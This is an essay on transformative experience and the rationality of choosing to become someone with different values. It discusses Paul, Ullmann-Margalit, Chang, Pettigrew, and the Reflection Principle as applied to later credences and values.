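# Transformative Experience and Deferring to the Values One Will Hold Afterwards

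## Choices that change what a person values

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and also changes what she cares about most. The usual example is having a first child. Other examples are going to war and gaining a sense that one has always lacked. People can often choose whether to go through such an experience, and this choice poses a problem for the standard theory of rational decision, in which a person weighs the possible results of each option by how much she values them. If one of the options will change her values, she could use either her current values or the ones she will hold afterwards, and the best option may depend on which set she uses.

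The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, proposed that decision theory suits only ordinary, middle-sized decisions. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale University, gave the subject its present name and definitions in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, and much of the debate since then has been about whether anyone can rationally make a choice that will change what they value. The underlying question is whether the values a person will hold after the change have any authority over what she chooses now.

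### Credence, utility and expected utility

The standard theory, expected utility theory, starts from two facts about a person. One is how likely she thinks various things are. A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 (she is certain that something is false) and 1 (she is certain that it is true). The other is how much she values the ways things might turn out, and a utility function records this by assigning a number to each possible outcome. To get the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence that it will come about if she takes that option, and adds up the results. In symbols, for an option *a* and the possible states of the world *s*:

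V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* ‖ *a*) × U(*a* & *s*)

Here P(*s* ‖ *a*) is her credence in *s* on the supposition that she does *a*, and U(*a* & *s*) is the utility of doing *a* and ending up in *s*. According to the theory, a rational person takes the option with the highest total, or any of those tied for highest.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book-length treatment of the problem, introduces all this with a learner driver who is deciding whether to practise for a test. Suppose she values passing after practice at 8, failing after practice at 1, passing without practice at 10 and failing without it at 2. (She dislikes practising.) Suppose too that her credence in passing is 0.9 if she practises and 0.5 if she does not. Then:

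- Practising: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3
- Not practising: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

So she should practise. If she were more confident and put her chance of passing without practice at 0.7, skipping practice would come to 7.6, and she should skip it.

A utility function has no fixed zero or unit. If every utility in the example is doubled and increased by 1, the options come to 15.6 and 13, but their order and the person's values are unchanged. Pettigrew compares this with temperature. 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning independent of the scale. Likewise, it is meaningless to say that the learner values one outcome four times as much as another. The order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same when the scale changes. The lack of a fixed zero and unit hardly matters when there is only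 one set of values, but it matters a good deal when somebody tries to put two sets on one scale.

Some theorists treat a utility function as only a summary of a person's preferences among options. Pettigrew and Paul both take utilities to be something psychologically real, such as the strength of a person's desires or how good each outcome seems to her. On their reading, a change of values is a change in the person herself, which she may be able to foresee and think about beforehand.

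The learner's values don't change between the decision and the test, so there is no question of which values the calculation should use. A post on the OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, makes the same point about taking an umbrella on a walk. The walker can expect to care about staying dry as much in ten minutes as he does at the door, but he cannot expect his values to stay the same if he becomes a parent.

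### Epistemic and personal transformation

Some experiences change what a person knows without changing her values. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, explains them through Mary, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she first sees it. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative because it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way. Tasting Vegemite is an everyday example for anyone who has tasted neither it nor anything close to it, since reading about the flavour does not help much. Paul grants that tasting Vegemite rarely changes more than what a person knows.

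A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences or values, and this can happen without the person learning what something new is like. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, although he has a dry wit and knows he could join in and enjoy it. Giang would like to make a little more room for frivolity. His friend Gail has the balance he admires, and he feels sure that if he spends more time with her, his preferences will move towards hers. He already knows what joking is like, so the change would be in his priorities. Pettigrew does not classify the case as a transformative experience in Paul's sense, and calling it an "experience" is a stretch, since no single event causes the change. But values often change in this way. Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that such changes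 can be gradual or abrupt and may have no specific catalyst.

However, the purely personal cases are not the only slow ones, since love also develops in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a relationship that begins with a smile, then a coffee, then a dinner. None of these steps transforms either partner, but decades later they share an intimacy that neither could have imagined and that has transformed what both of them want.

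Paul uses the term "transformative experience" only for experiences that are both epistemically and personally transformative. Her main example is becoming a parent. A new parent becomes attached to a particular child, and what the attachment is like depends on who that child turns out to be, so nobody can experience it in advance. Paul claims that for most people, though not all, the attachment also rearranges everything else they care about. Gaining a sense can also be transformative in both ways. In a talk for the website Edge, she describes a man, deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. He does not know what hearing is like, and hearing may change how he lives and what matters to him.

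Paul's (2014) best-known case comes from *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book. A person has a single, irreversible chance to become a vampire. These vampires are modern and fairly humane, and drink the blood of cows and chickens. All the person's friends have already accepted, and they say that their lives have a meaning they never had before and that a mere human cannot understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is some evidence, but they now have the preferences of vampires, while the person deciding still has human ones.

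The relation between the two changes is less clear than the definition suggests. Paul (2022), in *At the Still Point of the Turning World*, holds that the discovery causes the change of values. On this view, a recruit who learns in battle what killing and loss are like comes to care about different things because of what he has learned. The Stanford entry allows that the two changes might occur together without one causing the other. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey for cognitive scientists, lists the matter among the open empirical questions. The answer affects how much authority the new values have, because a person has more reason to trust values that came from learning something than values that merely appeared at the same time.

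Paul also says that the veteran is, strictly speaking, the same person as the recruit, but a new self. Here, "present self" means the person before the change and "later self" means the person after it, whether or not the two are different people in any deeper sense.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case with made-up numbers, a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She now values having one at 4 and staying childless at 6. If she has the child, her values will change to 9 for having it and 3 for being childless. If she does not, her values will stay the same.

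| Whose values | Having the child | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 4 | 6 |
| Later self, if she has the child | 9 | 3 |
| Later self, if she stays childless | 4 | 6 |

If we assume for simplicity that she is certain of all this, the expected utility of each option is just the utility of its one outcome. She should then stay childless by her present values, 6 to 4, but have the child by the values she would hold as a parent, 9 to 3. Paul describes a very similar case in the Edge talk, in which a person loves her child-free life and doesn't want children, while all the research and all her friends indicate that she would rate parenthood far higher once she was a parent.

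The woman cannot decide whether to have a child by deferring to the values she will hold afterwards, because those values depend on what she chooses. If she has the child, she will be glad to be a parent, and if she does not, she will be glad to be childless, so either choice will look right in hindsight. In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers the reverse case, in which a person will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she stays single, so either choice will look wrong. In one of Pettigrew's milder cases, by contrast, Erik's pension scheme offers him, for an extra £50 this month, a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now and probably will not then, but he expects to lose the taste for it whether or not he pays, so he has only one set of later values to consider.

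Bykvist judges a life by how a person feels about it while she is leading it. For the table, this seems to mean comparing the parent's 9 for her life with the childless woman's 6 for hers, which favours having a child. These ratings come from different selves, so the comparison depends on the assumption that both use the same scale.

The 4 and the 6 are meant to measure only what the woman values about the two lives themselves, before she has decided how much the parent's view of them should count. Pettigrew considers the objection that a person's present utilities already cover everything she cares about, including how much consideration she wants to give to her values at other times. Perhaps they do, but then the woman still has to decide how much consideration to give those values before she can write down the 4.

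### Knowing, comparing and deferring

Three questions about the woman's later values are easy to confuse: whether she can know them, whether she can compare them with her present values, and whether she has any reason to defer to them now.

The 9 is given in the table, but in life she would need a source for it. She can ask other parents how they feel and learn from surveys how common the feeling is. Whether that is enough depends partly on what "knowing" her later values requires. Paul points out that a person can know that an experience will be awful or wonderful without knowing how it will be awful or wonderful. She thinks a person who lacks the second kind of knowledge cannot properly judge what the experience would mean for her.

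Suppose the woman knows that the parent will strongly prefer having the child. She may still be unable to compare the strength of that preference with her own. The parent favours the child by 6 points, while the present self favours childlessness by only 2. But dividing both of the parent's numbers by ten, to 0.9 and 0.3, would describe the same preference equally well and reduce the margin to 0.6. Neither utility function determines which version should be compared with the present self's 4 and 6.

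Even if the woman knows her later values and has a common scale for them, it is a further question whether they should influence her choice. Two cases in the OUPblog post prompt opposing intuitions. In the first, a man who loves Disney World could pay a high price now for a year's pass that becomes valid when he turns eighty, when he expects to value it little. That seems a waste of money, so his later values apparently count for something. In the second, the same man could make an unchangeable will that leaves everything to a health charity working in very poor places. He expects to drift to the political right as he ages, and he abhors the views he expects to hold. Giving those views full weight in the will seems wrong. He might give a later self less weight the further its values are from his own, but a person who always chose that way would never let himself change very much.

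Philosophers have given four main answers to the question of which values have authority. Ullmann-Margalit and Paul argue that a person cannot settle such a choice by weighing values, so the woman cannot use either row of numbers to decide. Others hold that later values are better informed, since the parent she would become has lived through what her present self can only guess at. They model deference to later values on the Reflection Principle, a rule for deferring to one's own later beliefs. Pettigrew argues that past, present and later selves all count, and that he should have treated himself as a collective of these selves when deciding whether to adopt a child. A fourth group holds that present values keep their authority, and that the woman may give weight to the parent's view only so far as something she values now gives her reason to.

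The same questions also arise when a person sets out to reflect on her values through reading, argument and years of talk with people who disagree with her. She may finish with values she does not hold now, and she would have little need to reflect if she could say beforehand what they would be. She may well approve of them afterwards, but she might also have approved of the different values that other reading would have led her to, just as the parent and the childless woman are each content with where they ended up. A society that reflects together is in a similar position, whether its members guide the process themselves or let an AI system do it.

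## The view that such choices cannot be made by weighing values

In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newton's laws, which work for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. She suggests that decision theory likewise breaks down for both small and big decisions. A small decision, in her sense, is one where the reasons are evenly balanced, as when a person takes one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. She and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking", and kept the word "choosing" for cases where a person has a reason to prefer one option. Big decisions pose a different problem, because the person's reasons change along with her life.

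### Opting, converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit calls making a big decision knowingly "opting". *Opting*, an earlier version of the paper from 1984–85, gives it four marks. First, it is likely to transform the core of the person, meaning both her beliefs and her utilities, and to do so fairly abruptly. Second, it is irrevocable, or at least prohibitively hard to reverse. (Ullmann-Margalit adds that going back may not even make sense, since the person who would have to go back is no longer the one who left.) Third, the person believes that she has a real choice between at least two options, and that the choice will change her core for good. Fourth, the option she rejects stays with her. A biographer can usually leave out the options somebody rejected, but a life of Edward VIII would make little sense without the throne he gave up for marriage. Ullmann-Margalit calls this the "shadow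 presence" of the rejected option, and thinks a person may go on measuring her life against it.

The shadow may be part of why such decisions are painful. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, discusses John McCoy and Tomer Ullman's puzzle about why people enjoy imagining transformative choices but agonise over real ones. McCoy and Ullman suggest that a real choice permanently rules out some of a person's possible selves before she can find out what they would have been like.

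A convert also knows that she is changing her life, but she feels compelled and does not believe that she has a choice. Afterwards she tends to see her old life as wrong or wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that the Apostles were converts, and that Tolstoy was one when he went to live among the peasants. Conversion in Ullmann-Margalit's sense depends on how the person sees the change, so a change of religion need not count. Heine and Mahler, for example, became Christians to remove obstacles to their careers, and may have opted rather than converted.

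A drifter, by contrast, knows that she is deciding but not that the decision is big. She takes one small step after another and can see only in retrospect that they added up to a marriage or a career. Ullmann-Margalit's literary examples are Anna Karenina, who opts for her affair, and Effi Briest, who drifts into hers.

The demand for a justification applies mainly to opting, because causes and motives move the convert more than reasons do, and the drifter has reasons only for her next step. The woman deciding whether to have a child is opting if she sees how much is at stake. One of her options is to carry on with her present life, but Ullmann-Margalit notes that even this life may not be quite what it was, because the option she rejected will continue to affect it. The earlier assumption that her values stay the same if she remains childless is therefore a simplification.

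### Why neither the old nor the new values can justify opting

Ullmann-Margalit imagines someone who conscientiously does everything the standard theory requires before opting. But opting changes his beliefs and desires, and so changes his basis for judging what it is rational to do. She calls this basis a person's "rationality base".

People revise their beliefs and desires all the time, but Ullmann-Margalit argues that opting is different because it changes how a person organises her experience and comes to assign probabilities and utilities at all. This level lies between the general rules of rationality, such as the rule to maximise expected utility, which can stay as they are, and particular credences. Decision theorists have known for decades how to handle changes in particular credences, by calculating the rest from the person's old credences and the few that a new experience has altered.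 Opting, which Ullmann-Margalit compares to a gestalt switch in which figure and ground change places, alters too many assignments at once for anyone to work out the new ones from the old. The person therefore has to reason from inside what Ullmann-Margalit calls the "prison" of her present base about options that will replace it with an unknown one.

However, the problem does not depend entirely on ignorance. In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. Eventually he had a child, became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy. He had known perfectly well what was coming, at least in outline. Still, the old person disapproved of the new one and the new one approved of himself, and she doesn't think there is a neutral position from which to say whether he opted rightly.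 "Who is asking?" she writes. "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" If the old preferences decide, they decide for somebody who will soon no longer hold them. If the new ones do, the choice supplies its own justification. (She thinks that preferences about one's own preferences are crucial to making sense of the story.)

It is unclear how deep the break has to be for this argument to work. Ullmann-Margalit talks of a different person, but her argument may need only a different personality. Pascal's Wager is the argument that a non-believer should try to acquire faith because the possible reward is infinite happiness, and Ullmann-Margalit reads it as an attempt to get people to opt for religion rather than convert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the philosopher Rebecca Chan that if faith would turn the non-believer into someone else in the sense that matters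 for self-interest, the believer's happiness is no benefit to him. Ordinary parents do not seem to change that much, since most of them do care beforehand about how they will fare afterwards.

Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, distinguishes a second argument in Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 paper. According to this argument, people always give reasons from within some framework of basic beliefs and norms, so they cannot give reasons for the framework itself, just as nobody can prove the axioms of a deductive system from within it. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that people make their most fundamental choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". Ben-Menahem replies that nobody's beliefs form a deductive system. People cannot list their basic convictions, are often wrong about which ones are basic, and do give up basic convictions for reasons. Someone who becomes disillusioned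 with communism, or with life on a kibbutz, usually starts by noticing results she dislikes and only then questions the ideology behind them.

This is a good reply to the argument about axioms, but a weaker one to the argument about the break. The disillusioned communist has lived with her ideology and seen its results. A person about to opt has seen only the results of her present values, and the results that might justify the new ones don't exist yet.

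Ullmann-Margalit doesn't infer that people who opt are irrational, because her argument concerns only "rational" in the sense of optimal, not in the weaker senses of reasonable or not mad. In the earlier essay she left open whether anyone can opt reasonably, but she suggested a strategy of reducing the decision to an ordinary one. A couple can live together before they marry. A scholar offered a chair in a country she has never visited can teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, and by the time she has to decide, the decision may no longer be a big one.

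The strategy does not work for parenthood, since nobody can have a child for a trial year. It may also work less well than it seems to in the scholar's case. If the year abroad changes her values, she will judge the last step by values she acquired through the earlier steps. Taking small steps then starts to resemble drifting, although the scholar, unlike a drifter, has known all along that something big is at stake.

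### Paul's argument from missing value

Paul arrives at a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Ullmann-Margalit begins with the change in the person, and Paul with something the person cannot know. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To choose between two lives in the ordinary way, a person needs the subjective value of each, meaning the value of living through it.
2. This value depends on what the life is like, and if the experience is of a new kind, she can learn what it is like only by having it.
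3. So at the time of the choice, the subjective value of that option is missing.
4. The experience will also change her core preferences. Even if she somehow had the missing value, she would still have to settle whether her present preferences or her later ones should count.
5. So she cannot make the choice rationally in the ordinary way.

In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk for Edge, Paul (2014) illustrates the missing value with breakfast in Thailand. The menu offers pineapple, which the traveller likes, and durian, which she has never tasted. Some people call durian the king of fruits, while others compare eating it to having vanilla ice cream next to a sewer, and even chefs disagree. She can't choose the taste she prefers, because she has no preference between a taste she knows and one she doesn't. In Paul's words, the utility of tasting durian is "not defined".

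This is different from the uncertainty that decision theory was built to handle. The learner driver did not know whether she would pass, but she had a utility for passing and a utility for failing, and could weight them by her credences. The traveller has nothing to weight. Likewise, the woman's 6 for staying childless is fairly secure, because she knows that life. Paul would question the 4, which can only be a guess about an attachment to a child who does not exist. (Some critics reply that testimony and statistics can fill the gap.)

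The conclusion also has limits. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says that having a child can be a rational decision, but not if one makes it by imagining what it would be like to have one's child and putting a value on that. A queen who needs an heir, for example, has a reason that doesn't depend on what motherhood is like. Paul also sets aside plainly terrible experiences, since nobody needs to have been eaten by a shark to know that it would be horrible.

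The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the shark is a bigger problem than Paul allows. In *Transformative Choices* (2015), she points out that if a person can put a value on some experiences without knowing what they are like, then novelty alone cannot make the value unavailable. She also rejects the first premise. She discusses Mike May, who regained partial sight in 1999 after 43 years of blindness. Even if he could not have known beforehand what seeing is like, he could have known that sight might bring him closer to his wife and children and make him less dependent on other people. Chang holds that such things are good however they feel, and that they usually matter more than the feeling does. So May could have put at least a rough value on gaining sight. A woman can also put at least a rough value on having a child, since she can know that it would be better than being skinned alive.

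A rough value may not be enough, though. Suppose the woman can say only that having a child is worth between 3 and 9 to her. That is well above any form of torture, but the life she would be giving up is worth 6, the middle of the range. To decide, she would need a narrower range or some idea of which part of it is more likely.

Bykvist accused Paul of "texture fetishism" for caring so much about what experiences are like. Paul replies that objective values count but often do not settle the matter. In her example, a man blind from birth who gained sight could watch films and sunsets with his family, but he would lose the finely developed hearing and bodily sense by which he gets around, and his new vision would not make up for the loss. Similarly, a professional woman who has a child is likely to lose earnings and advancement. Paul thinks that people in this position want to know what each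 life would be like because they have to give one up, and that this is not frivolous. That seems right when the objective reasons are close, but when one side is clearly stronger, Chang's point stands and the missing value may not matter.

### Authenticity and the self on the other side

Paul thinks that even if the woman had a reliable number for the value of her life as a parent, there would still be something wrong with simply acting on it. If the happily child-free person in the Edge talk follows the research and maximises utility, she has to give up the self she has now, which Paul calls a kind of self-alienation.

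Paul proposes instead that the choice should be authentic. In her earlier work, this means that the person assigns the values herself instead of adopting them from others. By 2019 her emphasis has shifted, and a person chooses authentically if she understands that the choice may transform her in ways she cannot foresee and, with that in mind, chooses for the right reasons. Someone who has a child only because parents report being happy in surveys would not be choosing authentically, even if she turned out to be happy. Chang objects that listening to others does not make a choice any less one's own, because a person can accept that a report is reliable and still decline the risk. Paul agrees that people should listen to others, but she objects to deciding solely on the basis of such reports.

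People seem to care about authenticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), who asked people to choose between two possible partners. One was the better match according to a method the participants were told to treat as accurate, and the other was the better match by gut feeling. The participants strongly favoured the gut-feeling match, and in general they favoured intuition more when they thought a choice involved authenticity. This doesn't show that rationality requires authenticity, and a critic could take the same result as evidence that people ignore good advice when they most need it.

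Authenticity is hard to achieve here because the present self cannot take up the later self's point of view. Paul distinguishes two ways of imagining the future. A childless woman can imagine getting up at three in the morning for a crying baby while having the cares she has now. According to Paul, she cannot imagine that night as the mother would experience it, with a mother's cares. Yet only this would let her feel why the mother rates her life at 9. Jenann Ismael, another of Paul's critics, has more faith in imagination. Paul grants that novels and films can teach people a lot and make them more sympathetic, but to show their limits she suggests trying to tell a Vietnam veteran that you know what the war was like because you saw a film about it.

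She concludes from this that others may hold a person responsible for choosing a transformative experience without expecting that person to have known who she would become.

### Choosing for revelation

Paul proposes that if the woman cannot value the experience itself, she may still be able to value finding out about it. On this view, a person should ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become, or whether she would rather keep the life she has. Paul calls the discovery "revelation", and says that anyone who chooses it chooses it for its own sake. Expected utility theory does not have to change, because the options are now described in a way that lets the person put a value on each of them.

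*Choosing to be changed*, a paper on this proposal, gives the example of Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot know what the work would be like or how it would change her, but she does know whether she values new experiences and the changes they bring. If she does, it is rational for her to go, whatever it turns out to be like.

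The proposal has an attractive consequence for people who refuse. Paul says that someone who stays childless, even though she would have been happier as a parent, need not be perverse or confused about what is good for her. She may prefer to remain who she is.

The wish to discover, like the wish not to, belongs to the present self. The woman who has a child may find that she no longer cares much for discovery and wants a quiet life, in which case her two selves disagree about revelation just as they disagreed about parenthood. Paul seems to accept that the present self decides, since she describes the person who refuses parenthood as choosing in accordance with her current preferences. This position is coherent, but it answers the question in Paul's fourth premise by letting the present self decide, and it needs some argument for why she should. Ullmann-Margalit would presumably say that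 the person before the choice is only one of the parties. The appeal to revelation does identify a present preference that the woman can consult without knowing what parenthood is like.

The possibility of a terrible discovery is harder to deal with. Julia may come back from Syria traumatized. If revelation is valuable whatever it reveals, then a terrible discovery is worth as much as a wonderful one, and going to a war is as good a way to get that value as having a child. If the value of revelation depends on what it reveals, Julia still cannot assign it a value before she chooses, because she cannot know what she will discover.

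Paul could say that she has already excluded experiences that are plainly terrible, like the shark. But this excludes only disasters that are certain, not those that are likely. She also holds that a person can know that an experience would be awful without knowing how, so Julia can know that there is a fair chance of something awful. It would be strange to ignore this, and once Julia takes it into account, revelation is one consideration among several and she is back to weighing rough values. In the Edge talk, Paul herself says that it is fine to try durian because one values discovery, since little is at stake. She then turns to high-stakes choices as the ones that matter. It isn't obvious why a reason that suits choosing breakfast should also be the right one for going to war or having a child.

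In her 2019 replies she is more cautious. She says that people who authentically become parents open themselves to suffering as well as joy, and that a person has to ask, among other things, which selves are too dangerous even to consider. This is sensible advice, but calling a self dangerous means judging its value beforehand, at least roughly, so it seems that revelation alone cannot settle the choice.

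Choosing for the sake of revelation also doesn't help when every option is transformative. A person who must either emigrate or go to war will discover something either way. Paul says only that this person must choose which kind of life to discover. The philosopher Agnes Callard, who prefers an account based on aspiring to values one does not yet fully grasp, objects that people who choose revelation for its own sake have no way to rank one revelation above another.

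A child or a spouse might also reasonably hope to have been wanted for more than what they would reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paul could reply that this objection is a moral one and applies equally to choosing out of self-interest. That is true, but it doesn't make revelation a better reason for having a child. *Choosing to be changed* distinguishes two versions of the proposal. On the strong version, revelation is the only rational basis for a transformative choice. On the weak version, it is the basis to use if one wants to go by what the experience will be like. The paper attributes the weak version to Paul and argues that even so, revelation should often count for little. Julia values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a reason to go to Syria that she can see without imagining what it is like there, and that she could explain to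 anyone her decision affects.

### Creating a reason by committing oneself

Chang's own account starts from a disagreement with Paul and Ullmann-Margalit about what transforms the person. In their cases, something that happens after the choice changes the person. Chang thinks that making the choice can itself do this. Her examples include a rich Hollywood plastic surgeon who chooses to become a volunteer doctor in a war zone, and Gauguin, who left his wife and children to paint in Tahiti. Gauguin became someone committed to his art at his family's expense by choosing to go, before Tahiti could change him.

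Most theories of rational choice assume that choosing something cannot give a person a reason for it. If it could, a man could give himself a reason to jump off a cliff by choosing to jump, and a gangster could justify shooting his enemy in the kneecaps in the same way. Chang therefore holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, that a person can create a reason by an act of will only when her other reasons leave open what she should do. By "choosing" Chang means committing oneself, which takes more than a passing decision. Chang (2017) describes reasons as running out in hard choices, and it is then that commitment can create a new one.

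Some of a person's ordinary reasons depend on who matters to her. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang gives the example of Harry, who is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. People in general have no reason to give him the money, but his father or friend may well have one. On Chang's view, a woman whose reasons for and against having a child don't settle the choice can commit herself to having the child. Her commitment gives her a reason she lacked before and makes her someone for whom having the child is the right choice.

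This avoids some of the trouble with revelation. A commitment is to something in particular, so it can favour one transformation over another, and committing oneself to a future child sounds like a better reason for having one than curiosity. But it doesn't solve Paul's problem as she states it, because reasons that have run out are different from reasons that a person cannot yet know. If the subjective value of parenthood really is missing, the woman may be unable to tell which situation she is in. (Chang, who thinks that rough values are usually available, would not accept that it is missing.) In the running example her reasons have not run out, because 6 is more than 4, so on Chang's view she could not make parenthood the rational choice merely by committing herself to it. Where they have run out, she could commit herself just as well to staying childless, and Chang's account doesn't tell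 her which commitment to make. Her later self also may not keep the commitment.

### What later approval can justify

Whether a person chooses for the sake of revelation or out of commitment, her reason is one she has when she makes the choice, and it doesn't depend on her being glad afterwards. Paul gives a general argument against relying on later gladness in her reply to the psychologist Paul Bloom, whose dialogue with a vampire explores how far someone making such a choice should trust the people who have already made it. She asks him to suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy, and that experts predict the same for anyone else who has one. This is clearly no reason to have a lobotomy. Similarly, if becoming a vampire is what makes people want to be one, then their enthusiasm shows only that vampires like being vampires, even though becoming a vampire is not like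 having a lobotomy in other respects.

The same goes for the parent's 9, since the woman will hold that value only if she has the child. If later approval were enough to justify a change, it would justify any change that made people approve of it, by whatever means. On this view, deferring to later values is a mistake whenever the only reason to do so is that the person will hold them.

Ullmann-Margalit's argument also applies to the old person's judgement. If the new person's approval cannot show that the choice was right, it is hard to see how the old person's disapproval could show that it would be wrong, since each judges from a base of beliefs and desires that the other does not share. Paul is less even-handed, because she lets the present self refuse the experience.

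Neither shows that later approval is worthless as evidence. The contented lobotomy patient's approval is poor evidence because the operation has damaged her ability to judge. The parent can still judge, and unlike the woman who is deciding, she knows what it is like to love a particular child. If the parent's approval comes from something she has learned about that life, and not just from having grown to like it, the comparison with the lobotomy fails, and the woman may have a reason to take that approval into account.

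## The view that later values are better informed

People often adopt the opinion of someone who knows more than they do. A person's later self may know more, since she will usually know everything the present self knows plus what she has learned since. Philosophers who take this as a reason to defer to later values start from the theory of belief, which has an exact rule for such deference.

### Deferring to later beliefs

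Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a rule he had introduced in 1984, the Reflection Principle. Suppose a person will later have a certain credence in some claim. According to the principle, her credence in the claim on that supposition should be the same now. With P for her present credences and P′ for her credences at some later time:

P(A | P′(A) = x) = x

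The vertical bar means "given that". For example, if she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70% confident now. If she thinks it equally likely that she will be 60% or 70% confident, she should now be 65% confident. In general, her present credence should be the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

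P(A) = Σ x × P(P′(A) = x)

Van Fraassen motivates the principle with a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. His own manual implies that his morning forecast will be below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight. Something is wrong with the evening forecast, because he can already tell that he will lower it.

The principle is a theorem for a person who is certain that she will change her credences only by conditionalizing on what she learns. To conditionalize on some evidence is to adopt, as one's new credence in each claim, the credence one already had in it given that evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the barometer will fall overnight. Her credence in rain is 0.8 given that it falls and 0.4 given that it doesn't. Tomorrow she will therefore be at either 0.8 or 0.4, and her expected later credence is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. But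 0.5 must also be her credence in rain today, because the laws of probability make her overall credence the weighted average of her credences in the separate cases. More generally, if she will learn exactly one of E₁, …, Eₙ:

Expected P′(A) = Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(A | Eᵢ) = P(A)

The conditional form of the principle holds for the same reason. If she learned today that her credence will be 0.8 tomorrow, she could infer that the barometer will fall, and her credence today, given that it falls, is already 0.8.

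In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) states the assumptions behind such a proof. The person must be certain that she will conditionalize and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. She must know her own present credences. The things she might learn must cover every possibility, and no two of them can be true together.

### Later beliefs that deserve less trust

Briggs discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain she is about to take LSQ knows that in an hour she will be 99% confident that she can fly. The Reflection Principle requires her to be that confident now, which is absurd.

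The example does not refute the theorem, because it breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. Whether LSQ makes her respond wrongly to her evidence or accept false evidence, her later credence does not come from conditionalizing on something true. For such cases, Briggs proposes that the person estimate how much her later credence will exceed the one her evidence will support, and subtract this excess from the later credence. If LSQ has no bearing on whether people can fly, the excess is the whole difference between 0.99 and her present credence, so she should keep her present credence.

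The correction also allows you to trust your later self partially. In another of Briggs's cases, you are 90% certain that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so persuasive that you will be completely certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows it and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly. Your credence in heads now should therefore be 0.95, given that you will later be certain of heads.

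The method works only if a person can estimate the excess. Briggs imagines an agnostic deciding whether to do a doctorate at a university where all the professors are voluntarists, who think that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects that studying there would make her a theist. If the university would corrupt her standards, she should ignore the theism she foresees. If it would teach her to notice evidence that she now misses, she should move towards theism now. If it would do some of both, she should move part of the way. The same possibilities apply to the woman who expects parenthood to change her values, and she can't use the Reflection Principle to find out which of them is true.

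Van Fraassen does not accept that cases like LSQ refute his principle. He imagines a scientist who isn't a materialist, but whose team discovers that materialism in philosophy is due to a dietary deficiency. The scientist then learns that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should resolve to change his mind only for good reasons, rather than forecast his conversion as he might forecast grey hair. If the deficiency is too strong for him to keep this resolution, then his later materialism won't really be his opinion, and the principle doesn't apply to it.

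Van Fraassen's account seems fair for many beliefs, but a transformative change of values falls somewhere between the two cases it allows for. New parents don't usually decide, for good reasons, to love their children. Nor would anyone say that a parent's love is a disability that prevents her from having values of her own.

Pettigrew instead weakens the principle. His Weak Reflection Principle requires a person to match her expected later credences only if she knows that they will be rational and that she will reach them by a rational process, which excludes LSQ.

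### Values as beliefs about what is valuable

The simplest way to extend the rule to values is to treat values as a kind of belief. Objectivism about value, as Pettigrew describes it, holds that there is one correct utility function and that a person's own utilities express her beliefs about it. She may be unsure which function is correct. The utility she assigns to an outcome is then the average of the utilities it might really have, weighted by her credences:

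U(*a* & *s*) = Σ P(OU is correct ‖ *a*) × OU(*a* & *s*)

OU stands for each utility function that might, as far as the person deciding knows, be the correct one. Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who for years wanted above all to be a musician in a band and now wants to study particle physics. An objectivist would say that Blandine has changed her mind about how valuable the two lives are. Some parents talk as though they had changed their minds about value in the same way when they say holding their baby taught them how important family is.

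If values are beliefs of this sort, the Reflection Principle answers the question of which values should decide. Pettigrew proves that a person who satisfies the principle will value each option now at the average of the values she expects to assign to it later. The proof assumes that at both times she treats what is valuable as independent of which state the world is in. Her present and later selves then can't give conflicting advice, because her present self has already taken the later one into account.

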